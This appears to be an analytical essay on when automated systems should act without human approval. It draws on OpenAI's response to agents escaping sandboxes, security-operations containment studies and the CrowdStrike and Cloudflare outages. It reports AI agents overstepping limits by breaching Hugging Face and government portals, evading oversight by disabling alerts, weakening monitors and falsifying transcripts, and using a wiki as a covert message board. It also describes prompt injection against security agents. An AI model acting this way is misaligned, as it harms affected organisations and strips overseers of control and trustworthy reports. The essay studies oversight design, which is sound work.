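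### From carrying on to stopping

OpenAI extended its reasoning monitors to all training and evaluation runs in which a model uses tools and is at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It also changed its alert procedure and now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and responders may end the run immediately. OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

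Under the new rule, uncertainty is itself a reason to stop a run, whereas previously a run continued unless someone found a reason to stop it. If the rule had applied on 19 July and the 12:03 alert had counted as severe, staff would have had to pause the suspect work by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

In August, people still had to carry out the pause themselves. OpenAI was building a system that would end an evaluation automatically if the person it paged did not respond within a short time, so the agents would no longer keep running when that person was asleep, busy or unsure. The company described fully automatic shutdown for severe cases as an eventual goal.

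A small calculation shows why stopping can be the better default even when most alerts are false. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *H* the harm that an immediate pause would prevent and *C* the cost of pausing a harmless run. Pausing has the lower expected cost when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If ignoring a real alert would do 99 times as much harm as pausing needlessly, responders should pause whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1%. This rule suits evaluations well because no customer depends on them and staff can run them again. Interrupting a long training run does more harm, and interrupting a hospital's network or a payment system does even more.

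Frequent false alarms could undermine the rule. People who are paged several times a night may start dismissing the pages, much as users tire of approving routine actions. Managers may also raise the threshold for what counts as severe. OpenAI has not published how many pages its monitors send or how many are false alarms.

In August, OpenAI estimated that the monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face in July. By late October, it had replayed the recorded activity through an expanded system. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A half-hour limit on the responders' decision would have left ample time before the breach.

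The replay is weaker evidence than a new incident would be. During its investigation, OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in July. If the system used in the replay included those improvements, it was tested on behaviour it had already been improved to recognise. A replay also cannot show how responders would have acted on the alert, and on 27 June the responders had let the run continue.

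### The new rule in practice

A real test came on Sunday 20 September 2026, when a model in training, trying to identify the author of a blog post, found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a chatbot outside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's report, as cited in DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, the model received its first outside reply at 09:50, the monitors raised a highest-priority alert at 10:02, and a person acknowledged it at 10:05. The run continued until 12:34.

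The automatic shutdown had failed, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that someone stopped the run by hand. Because the alert was not a false positive, OpenAI's rule required a pause about half an hour after the page, but the pause came about two hours late. The press accounts do not explain why the shutdown failed or why the person who had acknowledged the alert did not stop the run sooner.

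| | 19 July | 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| From alert to first action to stop the run | 5 hours 34 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Limit under the August rule | none yet | 30 minutes |

Detection had clearly improved by September. In July the agents attacked Hugging Face for days without triggering an alert at OpenAI, whereas in September an alert came 12 minutes after the first outside reply. The damage was also small. The model sent 18 more questions to the chatbot, failed at its task and reported the failure. An agent as capable as those of July could have done much more in two and a half hours. Business Today credits the quick alert with letting the team investigate while training continued, but the rule was meant to stop the run while people were still in doubt.

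OpenAI then looked for similar cases and found several. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that other agents had reached outside services by the same kind of route, and that the monitors had not given all of these cases the severity rating OpenAI expected. An alert rated too low does not start the 30-minute clock. As with the alert of 27 June, some warnings also led to the wrong conclusion. An agent's failure to get the information it wanted was sometimes taken as a sign that it had failed to get out, even though its requests had reached outside services.

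OpenAI responded by adding two independent blocks, either of which should prevent this kind of escape on its own, and by reviewing its procedures for intervening. Better limits like these reduce how often people have to react within half an hour.

The company also stopped work on a much larger scale. It had already announced a two-week pause in August to part of its newest models' training and kept its largest planned run on hold. On 25 September it suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as saying that it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, takes the September escape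 as a sign that the improvements made after the Hugging Face break-in were insufficient.

Unlike automatic pauses, these company-wide pauses began only after executives had studied what had gone wrong and decided on them. The second came five days after the escape that OpenAI's incident report links it to. The pauses gave staff time to repair the safeguards, but taking days to decide is too slow to contain an agent that can act within hours. The pauses do show that OpenAI's leaders were willing to accept long delays to their main work, which makes it more credible that they would accept short delays from false alarms.

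Several other incidents that came to light in the autumn are weaker evidence about the new rule, because they began before it existed. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for medical services. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this only on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. For 54 days, nobody at the company knew of an incident it might have stopped or reported. OpenAI has since notified dozens of organisations about agents that bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems.

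Outsiders depend on such disclosures, which have not always been prompt. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, OpenAI did not at first reveal, while it was dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face attack, that one of its models had taken over a public wiki page and used it as a message board for agents.

A harder problem appeared in October. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had interfered with an internal monitoring system while working on two coding tasks. OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" and was assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. METR and OpenAI differ somewhat on how far the July agents had managed something similar. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated,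 whereas OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors read.

A rule triggered by an alert gives no protection if an agent has switched the alert off. The person on call can't tell a disabled monitor from a well-behaved agent, because no page arrives in either case. The monitor could confirm at short intervals that it is working, and the run could stop automatically if a confirmation doesn't arrive. This would apply the same default to the monitor as to the responder, provided that the agents can't forge the confirmation or disable the shutdown.

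## Stopping an intrusion without waiting for an analyst

OpenAI loses some research time when it stops a test run by mistake, but a company that wrongly cuts off one of its own systems may stop its staff from working or its customers from paying. Security firms quoted in CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks* say that fear of this keeps many organisations from automating containment. Whether they should have a person approve containment depends on how long that person takes, how often they are right and how much harm a mistake would do.

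### One alert, from detection to containment

Detection software compares activity on a network with rules or learned patterns and raises an alert when something matches. An analyst then gathers evidence, judges whether the intrusion is real and, if so, contains it. In many security operations centres, a junior analyst investigates first and either dismisses the alert or passes it to a senior colleague, which can mean a second wait.

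Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, observed five junior analysts at a commercial centre as they thought aloud during 400 investigations. Ideally, an analyst first checks whether the alert matters to the organisation, then looks at related alerts, at what the affected computer normally does, and at the evidence of an attack. Kersten's group had found earlier that following this order raised the odds of a correct classification by 167%. For an analyst who is right 80% of the time, that would raise accuracy to about 91%. The five analysts often worked less methodically, and sometimes relied on assumptions instead of checking all the relevant evidence.

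For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two researchers worked as analysts at a large university's security operations centre during a 14-month study. They found that analysts spent much of a shift gathering evidence, which meant copying values from one tool into the next and waiting for results, and only a small fraction of the time making judgements.

There can also be a delay before anyone starts investigating an alert. Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed a break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research facility in Illinois, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker entered a database server through an account that had no password. Two minutes later, the server began scanning outside computers and the first alert fired. An analyst recognised the attack and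 cut the server off at 07:11, 3 hours and 27 minutes after that alert.

By then the server had triggered 1,100 alerts, nearly 8,000 times the four-hour average for a computer on that network. The evidence was clear, but Yang and colleagues do not say how much of the delay came before anyone looked at it. Meanwhile, an NCSA router that blocks suspicious addresses without human approval had blocked the attacker's scans for other weak servers inside the centre, made between 03:37 and 03:59. The server that the attacker already controlled stayed online until a person acted.

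NCSA's records suggest that night-time delays are a general problem. More attacks began outside working hours than during them, but analysts discovered most attacks during the working day, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning. Software that gathers evidence quickly shortens an analyst's work but not the wait before the analyst starts.

### How many alerts are real

NCSA's network monitor generated 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, averaging about 25,000 a day from December 2020 onward. The router handled 44.9% of these automatically, which left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. If all nine had worked seven hours every day and done nothing else, they would have had about 16 seconds per alert.

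Of the 14.4 million alerts in the later period, 1,114, or about 0.01%, belonged to successful attacks, and 1,101 of those came from the database break-in. Another 27% were attempts that the router had blocked. At least 49% were what Yang and colleagues call benign triggers, alerts that correctly matched a rule but had an acceptable explanation, such as a security test that NCSA had commissioned. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%. For someone deciding whether to cut off a machine, a benign trigger has the same effect as a false positive.

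Surveys of security staff give different figures. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) cites surveys that put false positives at 20 to 32% of alerts, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) cites one that puts them at 52%. The answers depend on what respondents count as a false positive, particularly whether they include alerts about failed attacks. NCSA's figures are more reliable because they come from logs, but they describe one research network that is unusually open to outside traffic.

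Automating the response to alerts would not have helped with four of the 11 successful attacks at NCSA between 2018 and 2022. These attacks set off no relevant network alert, and the centre learned of them from account owners or other sources.

### Analysts with and without AI help

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the best-controlled experiment, in which Bono, who works at Microsoft, tested an agent that the company sells. The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as phishing, which is fraud that tricks people into giving up passwords or installing malware. Bono randomly divided 167 outside security analysts into three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails to judge. One group worked without help. Another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had flagged as malicious at the top of the queue. The third group saw the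 emails in the same order but did not know that an AI had chosen it.

In normal use, the agent closes the emails it judges harmless, and analysts see only the rest. Bono calculates that analysts working this way would find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without help. About 83% of that gain comes from the shorter queue. When analysts with the agent had to review all 25 emails, they took about as long as the control group.

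The figure of 6.5 also depends on an agent that makes no mistakes, as was the case on the emails Bono collected. It falls to 3.1 when the agent is 80% accurate, which is close to what Microsoft measures internally, and a higher share of the emails are malicious. Analysts in the control group found 79% of malicious emails. When the agent closed the harmless ones, the share found was 88% with a flawless agent and 70% with an 80% accurate one, although the drop from 79% to 70% was small enough to be due to chance.

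To see how analysts respond to mistakes, Bono planted some false verdicts with plausible reasons.

| Agent's verdict | Outcome measured | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Judged the email malicious | 88% | 82% |
| "Not malicious", correct | Judged the email harmless | 86% | 65% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Judged a harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% |
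| "Not malicious", wrong | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |

The last row is strong evidence of automation bias. Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict missed the attack more than twice as often as those who judged the email unaided. A false "malicious" verdict made no clear difference. Reviewers still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared, none of which would have been caught without a review. Bono nevertheless concludes that analysts need not review emails the agent has cleared, because they mostly agree with it anyway. An organisation could instead have analysts review a sample of the cleared emails with the verdicts hidden. The control group, who worked unaided, caught 83% of the same kind of attack.

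*Beyond the Hype* (2025) compared analysts with and without an investigation tool made by Dropzone AI. The non-profit Cloud Security Alliance produced the report with Dropzone, which sells the tool. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025), analysts with the tool were 45% faster in one simulated scenario and 61% faster in the other. They were 97% accurate in the first scenario, compared with 86% for analysts without it, and 85% accurate in the second, compared with 81%. The Alliance claims in its summary that accuracy was 22 to 29% higher, but these scores imply relative gains of only 13% and 5%.

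Banstola and colleagues studied an AI agent that helped analysts with live alerts. It gathered evidence and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommended action, but it could not change anything on the network. Six experienced analysts at the university used it on 108 alerts between late April and July 2026. They kept the agent's verdict in 67% of cases. They deleted its recommended action on 34 of the 70 alerts that it did not judge harmless, in two cases because somebody had already taken that action. They never added a stronger action. An agent that could carry out its own recommendations would therefore have taken about 30 steps that the analysts thought unnecessary.

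Many of the disagreements arose because the analysts had local knowledge that the agent lacked. The agent was uncertain about 40 alerts, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved a tunnelling service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet, and the analysts knew that students on a university network often run one. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in agents trained for automatic defence, which choose containment actions quickly but struggle with context and with unfamiliar networks. But nobody independently checked the university's cases, so some of the actions that analysts deleted may have been right.

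The heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50% of their time, compared with their own estimates of how long the work took by hand. At first they used the agent on only three alerts in about four weeks. Then the researchers made it attach screenshots of the pages where it found its evidence. The language model could not produce images, so it could not have made up the screenshots, and analysts could confirm a claim at a glance without repeating the search. They used the agent on the other 105 alerts after this change.

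### The dispute at the RSAC conference

At RSAC, a large security conference in San Francisco in March 2026, several speakers said that human approval had become a liability. Francis deSouza, chief operating officer and president of security products at Google Cloud, called it "just too slow when you have an agentic attack" (IT Brew, *Will humans always be in the loop?*, 2026). *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) quotes him as saying that the response has to be "AI fighting AI". He cited attackers who move from one machine to the next in under 30 seconds, though the security company CrowdStrike put the average for criminals in 2025 at 29 minutes.

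Emma Smith, head of security at Vodafone, objected to requiring human approval because of scale. She said companies already rely least on security controls that depend on human behaviour, and that a human in the loop is "not the solution for the long-term". She would instead put people on the loop, where they learn from what the AI finds but don't review everything it does. Shaun Khalfan, her counterpart at PayPal, said his company already responds without human approval when it is certain a pattern is harmful.

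Erez Yalon, head of security research at the software-security firm Checkmarx, thinks most organisations are not ready. He told IT Brew that many lack mature enough security to support more staff, let alone an AI that controls their defences, and that he found it hard to consider "removing the humans completely" at the moment. David Boda, who is responsible for security at Nationwide Building Society, a British lender, would not let an agent lead his defence today, but he sees it as his job to make that possible because criminals will use the technology too.

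DeSouza runs a business that sells automated security, so he has an interest in his conclusion. But commercial interest doesn't explain the whole dispute, because Checkmarx also sells security products, and Smith, Khalfan and Boda, who all defend their own companies against attacks, disagree with each other. The dispute is partly about different decisions, since Khalfan was talking about known, harmful patterns, and Yalon and Boda about handing over the whole defence. Gonen Fink of Palo Alto Networks, another vendor, proposes a similar division in CRN's article, with automation for known threats and people for new ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Joe Slowik of Dataminr, which also sells security alerts, told an audience in June that processes driven by a human in the loop cannot keep up, but he expects people to keep making decisions with AI help.

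Randall Degges of the software-security firm Snyk suggested that a company record the AI's decisions, ask people whether they would have made the same ones, and stop requiring human review as agreement approaches 100%. Bono's results suggest that the reviewers should not see the AI's decision first, because seeing it raises agreement even when the AI is wrong. The agreement rate also doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do. A 1% error rate may be acceptable for laptops but not for the server through which everyone logs in.

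### A rule for when to act at once

The comparison of costs that favoured pausing OpenAI's test runs also works for containment. Let *p* again be the probability that an alert is real, *L* the extra loss if containment of a real attack waits for an analyst, and *C* the cost of wrongly cutting off a system. The system should act without asking when the expected cost of waiting is higher than that of acting at once:

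*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

The table applies this to an alert with a 60% chance of being real and a $50,000 extra loss from waiting. All the amounts are illustrative.

| | Laptop | Central login server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of wrongly cutting it off (*C*) | $2,000 | $400,000 |
| Expected cost of waiting | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected cost of acting at once | $800 | $160,000 |
| Better choice | Isolate at once | Ask first |
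| Probability above which acting at once is better | 3.8% | 88.9% |

The evidence is equally strong in both cases, and only the cost of a mistake differs. In practice, *L* would probably also be higher for the login server, because an attacker who controls it can reach much of the network. If waiting would cost more than about $267,000, the system should also cut off the login server immediately.

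The result also depends heavily on *p*, and 60% is far too high for a raw alert. At NCSA, about 0.01% of alerts belonged to successful attacks. At that probability, waiting has an expected cost of $5 and isolating the laptop costs almost $2,000, so even the laptop should stay connected until somebody has looked at the alert. The rule is useful only after software or people have combined enough evidence to separate likely attacks from other alerts.

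Test results can make stopping intrusions without an analyst seem easier than it is. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that an AI agent recognised 97.1% of real attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms. Attacks made up about 60% of the test cases, so when the agent called something an attack, it was right about 84% of the time. If only 0.01% of alerts were real attacks and the agent's error rates stayed the same, about one in 2,700 of its warnings would be right.

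### If the analyst can also be wrong

The rule treats the analyst as slow but always correct. *SIR-Bench* reports that experienced analysts working under time pressure recognise 85 to 90% of real attacks and reject 70 to 80% of false alarms. It attributes these ranges to operational data without naming a study, so they are rough.

Let *s* be the share of real attacks that the analyst recognises, *r* the share of false alarms they reject, and *M* the total loss if they dismiss a real attack. A wait then costs *L* when the analyst recognises the attack and *M* when they do not. Asking also prevents fewer wrongful shutdowns, because the analyst approves some of them. The system should now act at once when

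*p* × [*s* × *L* + (1 − *s*) × *M*] > (1 − *p*) × *r* × *C*

Because *M* is larger than *L* and *r* is below 1, the case for acting at once is stronger if the analyst makes mistakes. At the midpoints of the two ranges, asking first about the login server is still better only if an attack the analyst dismissed would cost less than $1.25 million.

This version still assumes that the analyst's judgement improves the estimate of *p*. An analyst who just accepts the software's verdict adds delay without preventing mistakes. This version also assumes that somebody answers. *L* grows with the wait, so a centre might sensibly ask before cutting off a server at noon, when an analyst can answer in minutes, but cut it off immediately at four in the morning, when an answer may take longer.

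*C* also depends on people, because it grows until somebody notices the mistake and reverses it. According to IT-Online, Slankamenac wants company leaders to decide where they can accept that "maybe one or two percent" of automatic actions are false positives, which staff would reverse by hand. Analysts would then check containment immediately after it happens instead of approving it beforehand.

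### Automatic containment in use

Microsoft includes automatic containment in its Defender security products. The software combines signals from computers, accounts and email into a single incident, works out which machines and accounts the attacker is using, and isolates or disables them. Security staff can reverse every action. Cybersecurity News, citing Microsoft's figures, reports that Defender disrupts about 35,000 incidents a month.

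Microsoft says that at least 99% of the detections that trigger containment are correct. If each of the 35,000 incidents involved one such detection, up to 350 a month would be mistakes. Microsoft itself judges which detections were correct, and it does not say how many attacks the software misses or how the mistakes affect customers. It tests new detectors without letting them act, then rolls them out in stages, which also limits the damage from a faulty update.

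If the alert has a 99% chance of being real, the basic rule would permit cutting off the login server, because the expected cost of waiting is $49,500 and that of acting is only $4,000. But an average over all detections may not hold for a particular kind of alert or an unusual network. One of Microsoft's newer functions, which automatically isolates whole devices, supports only workstations. The rule would lead to the same restriction while *p* is still in doubt, because wrongly isolating a workstation affects one person's computer.

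One error rate that does not come from a vendor is for NCSA's router, which its designers meant to block only patterns that indicate an attack with high confidence. Yang and colleagues found that the router handled 44.9% of all alerts, and that 17.5% of all alerts came from harmless activity it had blocked, so about 39% of the blocked alerts had an acceptable explanation. This is a share of alerts rather than of decisions to block an address, and a single busy scanner can produce thousands of alerts. Many of the router's mistakes probably did little damage, since blocking a security firm's test scan harms few people, but the same error rate would be intolerable in a system that disables employees' accounts.

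### Containment that an attacker provokes

An attacker can turn automatic containment against the organisation it protects. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a research paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describes how an attacker can trigger high-confidence detections so that the defensive system shuts out legitimate users. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), Enriquez tried this against Defender on a test network with 18 accounts, and the software disabled all of them, including the administrator's.

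High precision does not prevent this, because the detections are correct. An intruder is present and the accounts do show hostile activity. The rule also applies to one action at a time. Disabling any single account may be worth the disruption, but disabling all of them stops the organisation's work and locks out the people who could reverse the decision. A test on 18 accounts is weak evidence of how often this would succeed against a real company that has configured the software carefully.

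Organisations can reduce the danger with pre-set limits, such as a cap on how many accounts the software may disable without approval, and an emergency administrator account that it cannot act on. Defender lets customers exclude chosen accounts and devices, but Microsoft generally advises against this because exclusions leave gaps in protection. The company told CSO Online that customers should keep automatic containment on and make targeted exceptions where their operations need them.

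Staff also have to know what the software has done. Enriquez describes a 2025 incident in which an employee entered a password on a fraudulent website. Within minutes, Defender contained the intrusion by disabling the account and restricting logins on several devices. The analysts supervising it did not realise that these changes were automatic. They took them for signs of a spreading attack and called in senior management.

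An attacker may also try to mislead the agent by hiding instructions in the emails, logs and web pages it reads. Slankamenac warns against relying on a written instruction, such as one not to disable privileged accounts without approval, even though the agent will probably follow it. He would withhold the permission, so that the agent cannot disable such an account until a person approves the action.

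## Security rules sent to millions of machines at once

A mistaken containment decision usually cuts off one computer or account, but a faulty security rule can disable every machine that receives it. Security companies send out new rules within minutes or even seconds because attackers change their methods quickly. On 19 July 2024, an update sent this way by the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other organisations' websites, sent its own machines a file through a similar system that took down much of its network for hours.

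CrowdStrike's engineers wrote the faulty rule, and an ordinary database query produced Cloudflare's file, so no AI agent caused either outage. The cases matter for oversight because both spread faster than anyone could review them, and rules that an AI agent writes could spread just as fast.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the sensor went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules did not go through these stages, because the company designed the rules to respond quickly to new threats.

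The fault dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike added a new type of rule to the sensor. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of this type listed 21 input values, while the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because every rule of this type that CrowdStrike tested or released that spring accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it.

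At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The Content Validator, a program that checks rules before release, also expected 21 inputs and had passed the rule. CrowdStrike had relied on that check, a stress test from March and the success of the four earlier rules. On each computer that received the update, the sensor tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

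CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's figure of about 8.5 million affected devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, or an average of about 1,800 per second over the 78 minutes. CrowdStrike does not report when its staff noticed the crashes or what they first suspected, so it is unclear how much of that time they spent on diagnosis.

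Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it. It helped crashed computers much less, because the sensor stores its rules on disk and its driver loads early in startup. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the outage. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

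### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely a web request is to come from a bot (an automated program). The model reads a file that lists its "features", the traits of a request it uses for this prediction. A database query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network.

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers changed the database permissions. This gave the query access to a second set of tables, so it began adding duplicate rows to the file. The software that read the file normally handled about 60 features and had a fixed limit of 200. When a file exceeded the limit, the software failed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. Cloudflare (2025) says that the file doubled in size, but an increase from about 60 features to more than 200 is more than threefold, so its published figures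 are not quite consistent.

CrowdStrike's rule had passed a faulty check, while Cloudflare does not describe any check on its file before it went out. Cloudflare later resolved to treat files it generates itself as cautiously as it treats user input.

People noticed the failure quickly. Cloudflare dates the first errors to 11:28 in its timeline but 11:20 in its text. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, saw failures from about 11:30. An automated test raised the alarm at 11:31, and engineers started investigating at 11:32.

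The engineers took about two hours to find the cause. They first suspected a very large attack meant to overload the network. The permission change was spreading gradually through the database, so the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing. By coincidence, Cloudflare's public status page also went down, although it runs outside the company's network.

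By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file had caused the outage. They stopped distributing new versions at 14:24, sent out an older file, and had most traffic flowing again by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan to prevent similar failures, puts the outage at about two hours and ten minutes, but according to the timeline, the main repair came after about three hours and full recovery after more than five and a half.

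### What a human approver would have seen

Someone reading CrowdStrike's new rule would have seen 21 fields, as the definition required. To find the fault, they would have had to check in the sensor's source code how many values the sensor supplied, which nobody had done in nearly five months of testing and use.

Cloudflare's fault was easier to see. A person comparing the new file with the previous one might well have noticed the duplicate rows. But Cloudflare produced a new file every five minutes, or 288 a day, and almost all of them were sound, so reviewing them would likely cause approval fatigue. A program can count the rows and reject duplicates in every file.

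An earlier Cloudflare outage is better evidence, because a person did approve the rule that caused it. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes a new firewall rule meant to detect malicious scripts in web requests. The rule contained a search pattern that could force the software to try an enormous number of combinations. A colleague approved the change, it passed the automatic tests, and it was live worldwide within seconds. The rule used up the processing power of Cloudflare's web servers, and the service was down for 27 minutes.

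The pattern was dangerous because of how long it took to run, which is hard to judge by reading it. Graham-Cumming shows that a simplified version needs 23 steps to match a text of three characters and 555 steps for one of 22. The tests checked whether the rule blocked the right requests, not how much processing power it used. Afterwards, staff checked all 3,868 firewall rules by hand for the same weakness. People can search for a kind of fault they already know about, but the person who approved the rule had no particular reason to look for this one.

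The table compares the safeguards that might have caught the two later faults. The judgements are inferences from the companies' accounts.

| Safeguard | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Cloudflare, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads the file | Very unlikely to help | Might help, but 288 times a day |
| Automatic validation | Would work if it ran the rule in a real sensor | Would work if it rejected duplicates or oversized files |
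| Staged rollout | Would expose the crash on the first computers | Would probably expose the errors on the first servers |
| Off-switch | Too late for computers that had crashed | Would help once engineers knew what to switch off |
| Return to the last good version | Too late for computers that had crashed | Ended the main outage |

### Off-switches and the last good version

An off-switch is useful only if people can reach it. During the 2019 outage, Cloudflare's engineers identified the firewall as the cause by 14:00 and proposed disabling it worldwide at 14:02. They could not log in to their control panel, because the login system depended on the network that had failed, and some staff had also lost their access rights. They disabled the firewall at 14:07, and traffic was normal by 14:09. The firewall stayed off until 14:52, so customers went without one layer of protection for 45 minutes.

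An off-switch can also be faulty. On 5 December 2025, 17 days after the November outage, Cloudflare was protecting customers from a serious vulnerability in React, a widely used framework for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers released the main protective change gradually, but an internal testing tool could not handle it, so they turned the tool off with a switch that took effect on the whole network within seconds. They followed the standard procedure, but nobody had ever used the switch on that type of rule, and it triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. The outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

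People can also decide in advance what a machine should do with a file it cannot use. Cloudflare's software stopped in November, but it could have kept using the previous file, with slightly outdated bot scores. As with choosing a default for when no one answers, the machine has to do something before an engineer can investigate. The safest default depends on the product. Letting a few extra bots reach a news website does little harm, but a system that checks employees' logins should not let everyone in when it fails.

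### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a company releases a change to a small share of machines or users first and widens the release only if nothing breaks. Without stages, an approver has to predict whether a rule is safe on every machine, and the CrowdStrike case shows that this may be hard to judge from the rule itself. After each stage, the approver or a program can check from the results whether the machines that have the rule still work, without needing to understand the rule. Search engines use a similar method when they test ranking changes on some of their users.

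Suppose a company sends a rule to 8.5 million computers in four stages, reaching 0.1%, 1%, 10% and then all of them, and waits 15 minutes after each of the first three. The last computers get the rule 45 minutes after the first. If the rule crashes every machine it reaches and the company notices during the first wait, 8,500 computers crash instead of 8.5 million.

Rarer faults are harder to catch. By the rule of thumb for sampling, a first stage of 8,500 computers has a 95% chance of revealing a fault that affects about one machine in 2,800. If the fault affects one in 100,000, the chance is about 8%, and the company would probably discover it at a later stage.

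The first machines to receive a change must also resemble the rest. Cloudflare's December fault affected only customers who were on an older version of its software and used a particular set of firewall rules. A first stage without any such customers would not have revealed the fault.

Someone must also choose the right signs of trouble to monitor. In November, Cloudflare's older software gave every request a bot score of zero without producing errors. Customers who used that score to block bots would have turned away many real visitors. A monitor that only counted error pages would not have detected this.

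For ordinary software releases, Cloudflare's engineers choose these measurements in advance, and the system automatically reverses a release if the results look bad. People therefore set the limits and investigate failures, but they do not have to react within seconds. Cloudflare had not used this method for configuration changes, such as the bot file and December's off-switch.

### The case for sending rules at once

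The main objection to staging is that it leaves most customers unprotected while the first group tries out the rule. In May 2019 Cloudflare used its fast distribution to block attacks on a serious flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software, and Graham-Cumming reports a spike in attempts to exploit the flaw soon after its announcement. Attackers have since become faster. *The Internet Brief #2* (João, 2026) cites a report by Google's threat intelligence team of an AI framework that turns security patches into working attacks without human involvement. But the newsletter also attributes some outages in November 2026 to companies patching in a hurry.

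The choice again depends on expected costs. Let *b* be the probability that an update is faulty, *D* the damage if it reaches every machine at once, *d* the damage if the company stops it early, and *A* the loss from attacks that succeed because of the delay. Staging is better when

*b* × (*D* − *d*) > *A*

If one update in 1,000 is faulty and staging reduces the damage from $500 million to $1 million, the company should stage its updates unless the delay would cost more than $499,000 per update in successful attacks. These amounts are illustrative. During a live attack, the cost of delay may be far higher, but updates may also be more likely to be faulty because people are writing rules in a hurry.

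In 2019, Cloudflare decided to release firewall rules in stages but keep the option of an immediate worldwide release during active attacks. In December 2025, it went further and said that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". CrowdStrike decided to release its rules in stages and also let customers choose when and where to receive them. A hospital can then wait a little longer than a software company, but customers who wait also go longer without the new protection.

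The outages support staging because none of the changes that caused them was urgent. CrowdStrike's was a routine update to collect data on possible new attack techniques. The 2019 firewall rule was in a test mode that blocked nothing. Cloudflare's November outage began with a change to database permissions. In December, its engineers had already staged the urgent change and sent only the switch for the testing tool to all machines at once. An emergency exception would therefore have to cover only the protective rule, not every change made during an emergency.

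### What the companies changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list. It now tests every new rule instead of relying on the test of the first rule of each type. It sends rules to a small group of machines first, then to successively larger groups, and waits after each step to measure the effects. The company published this account 18 days after the outage, too early to show whether the new stages catch faults in practice.

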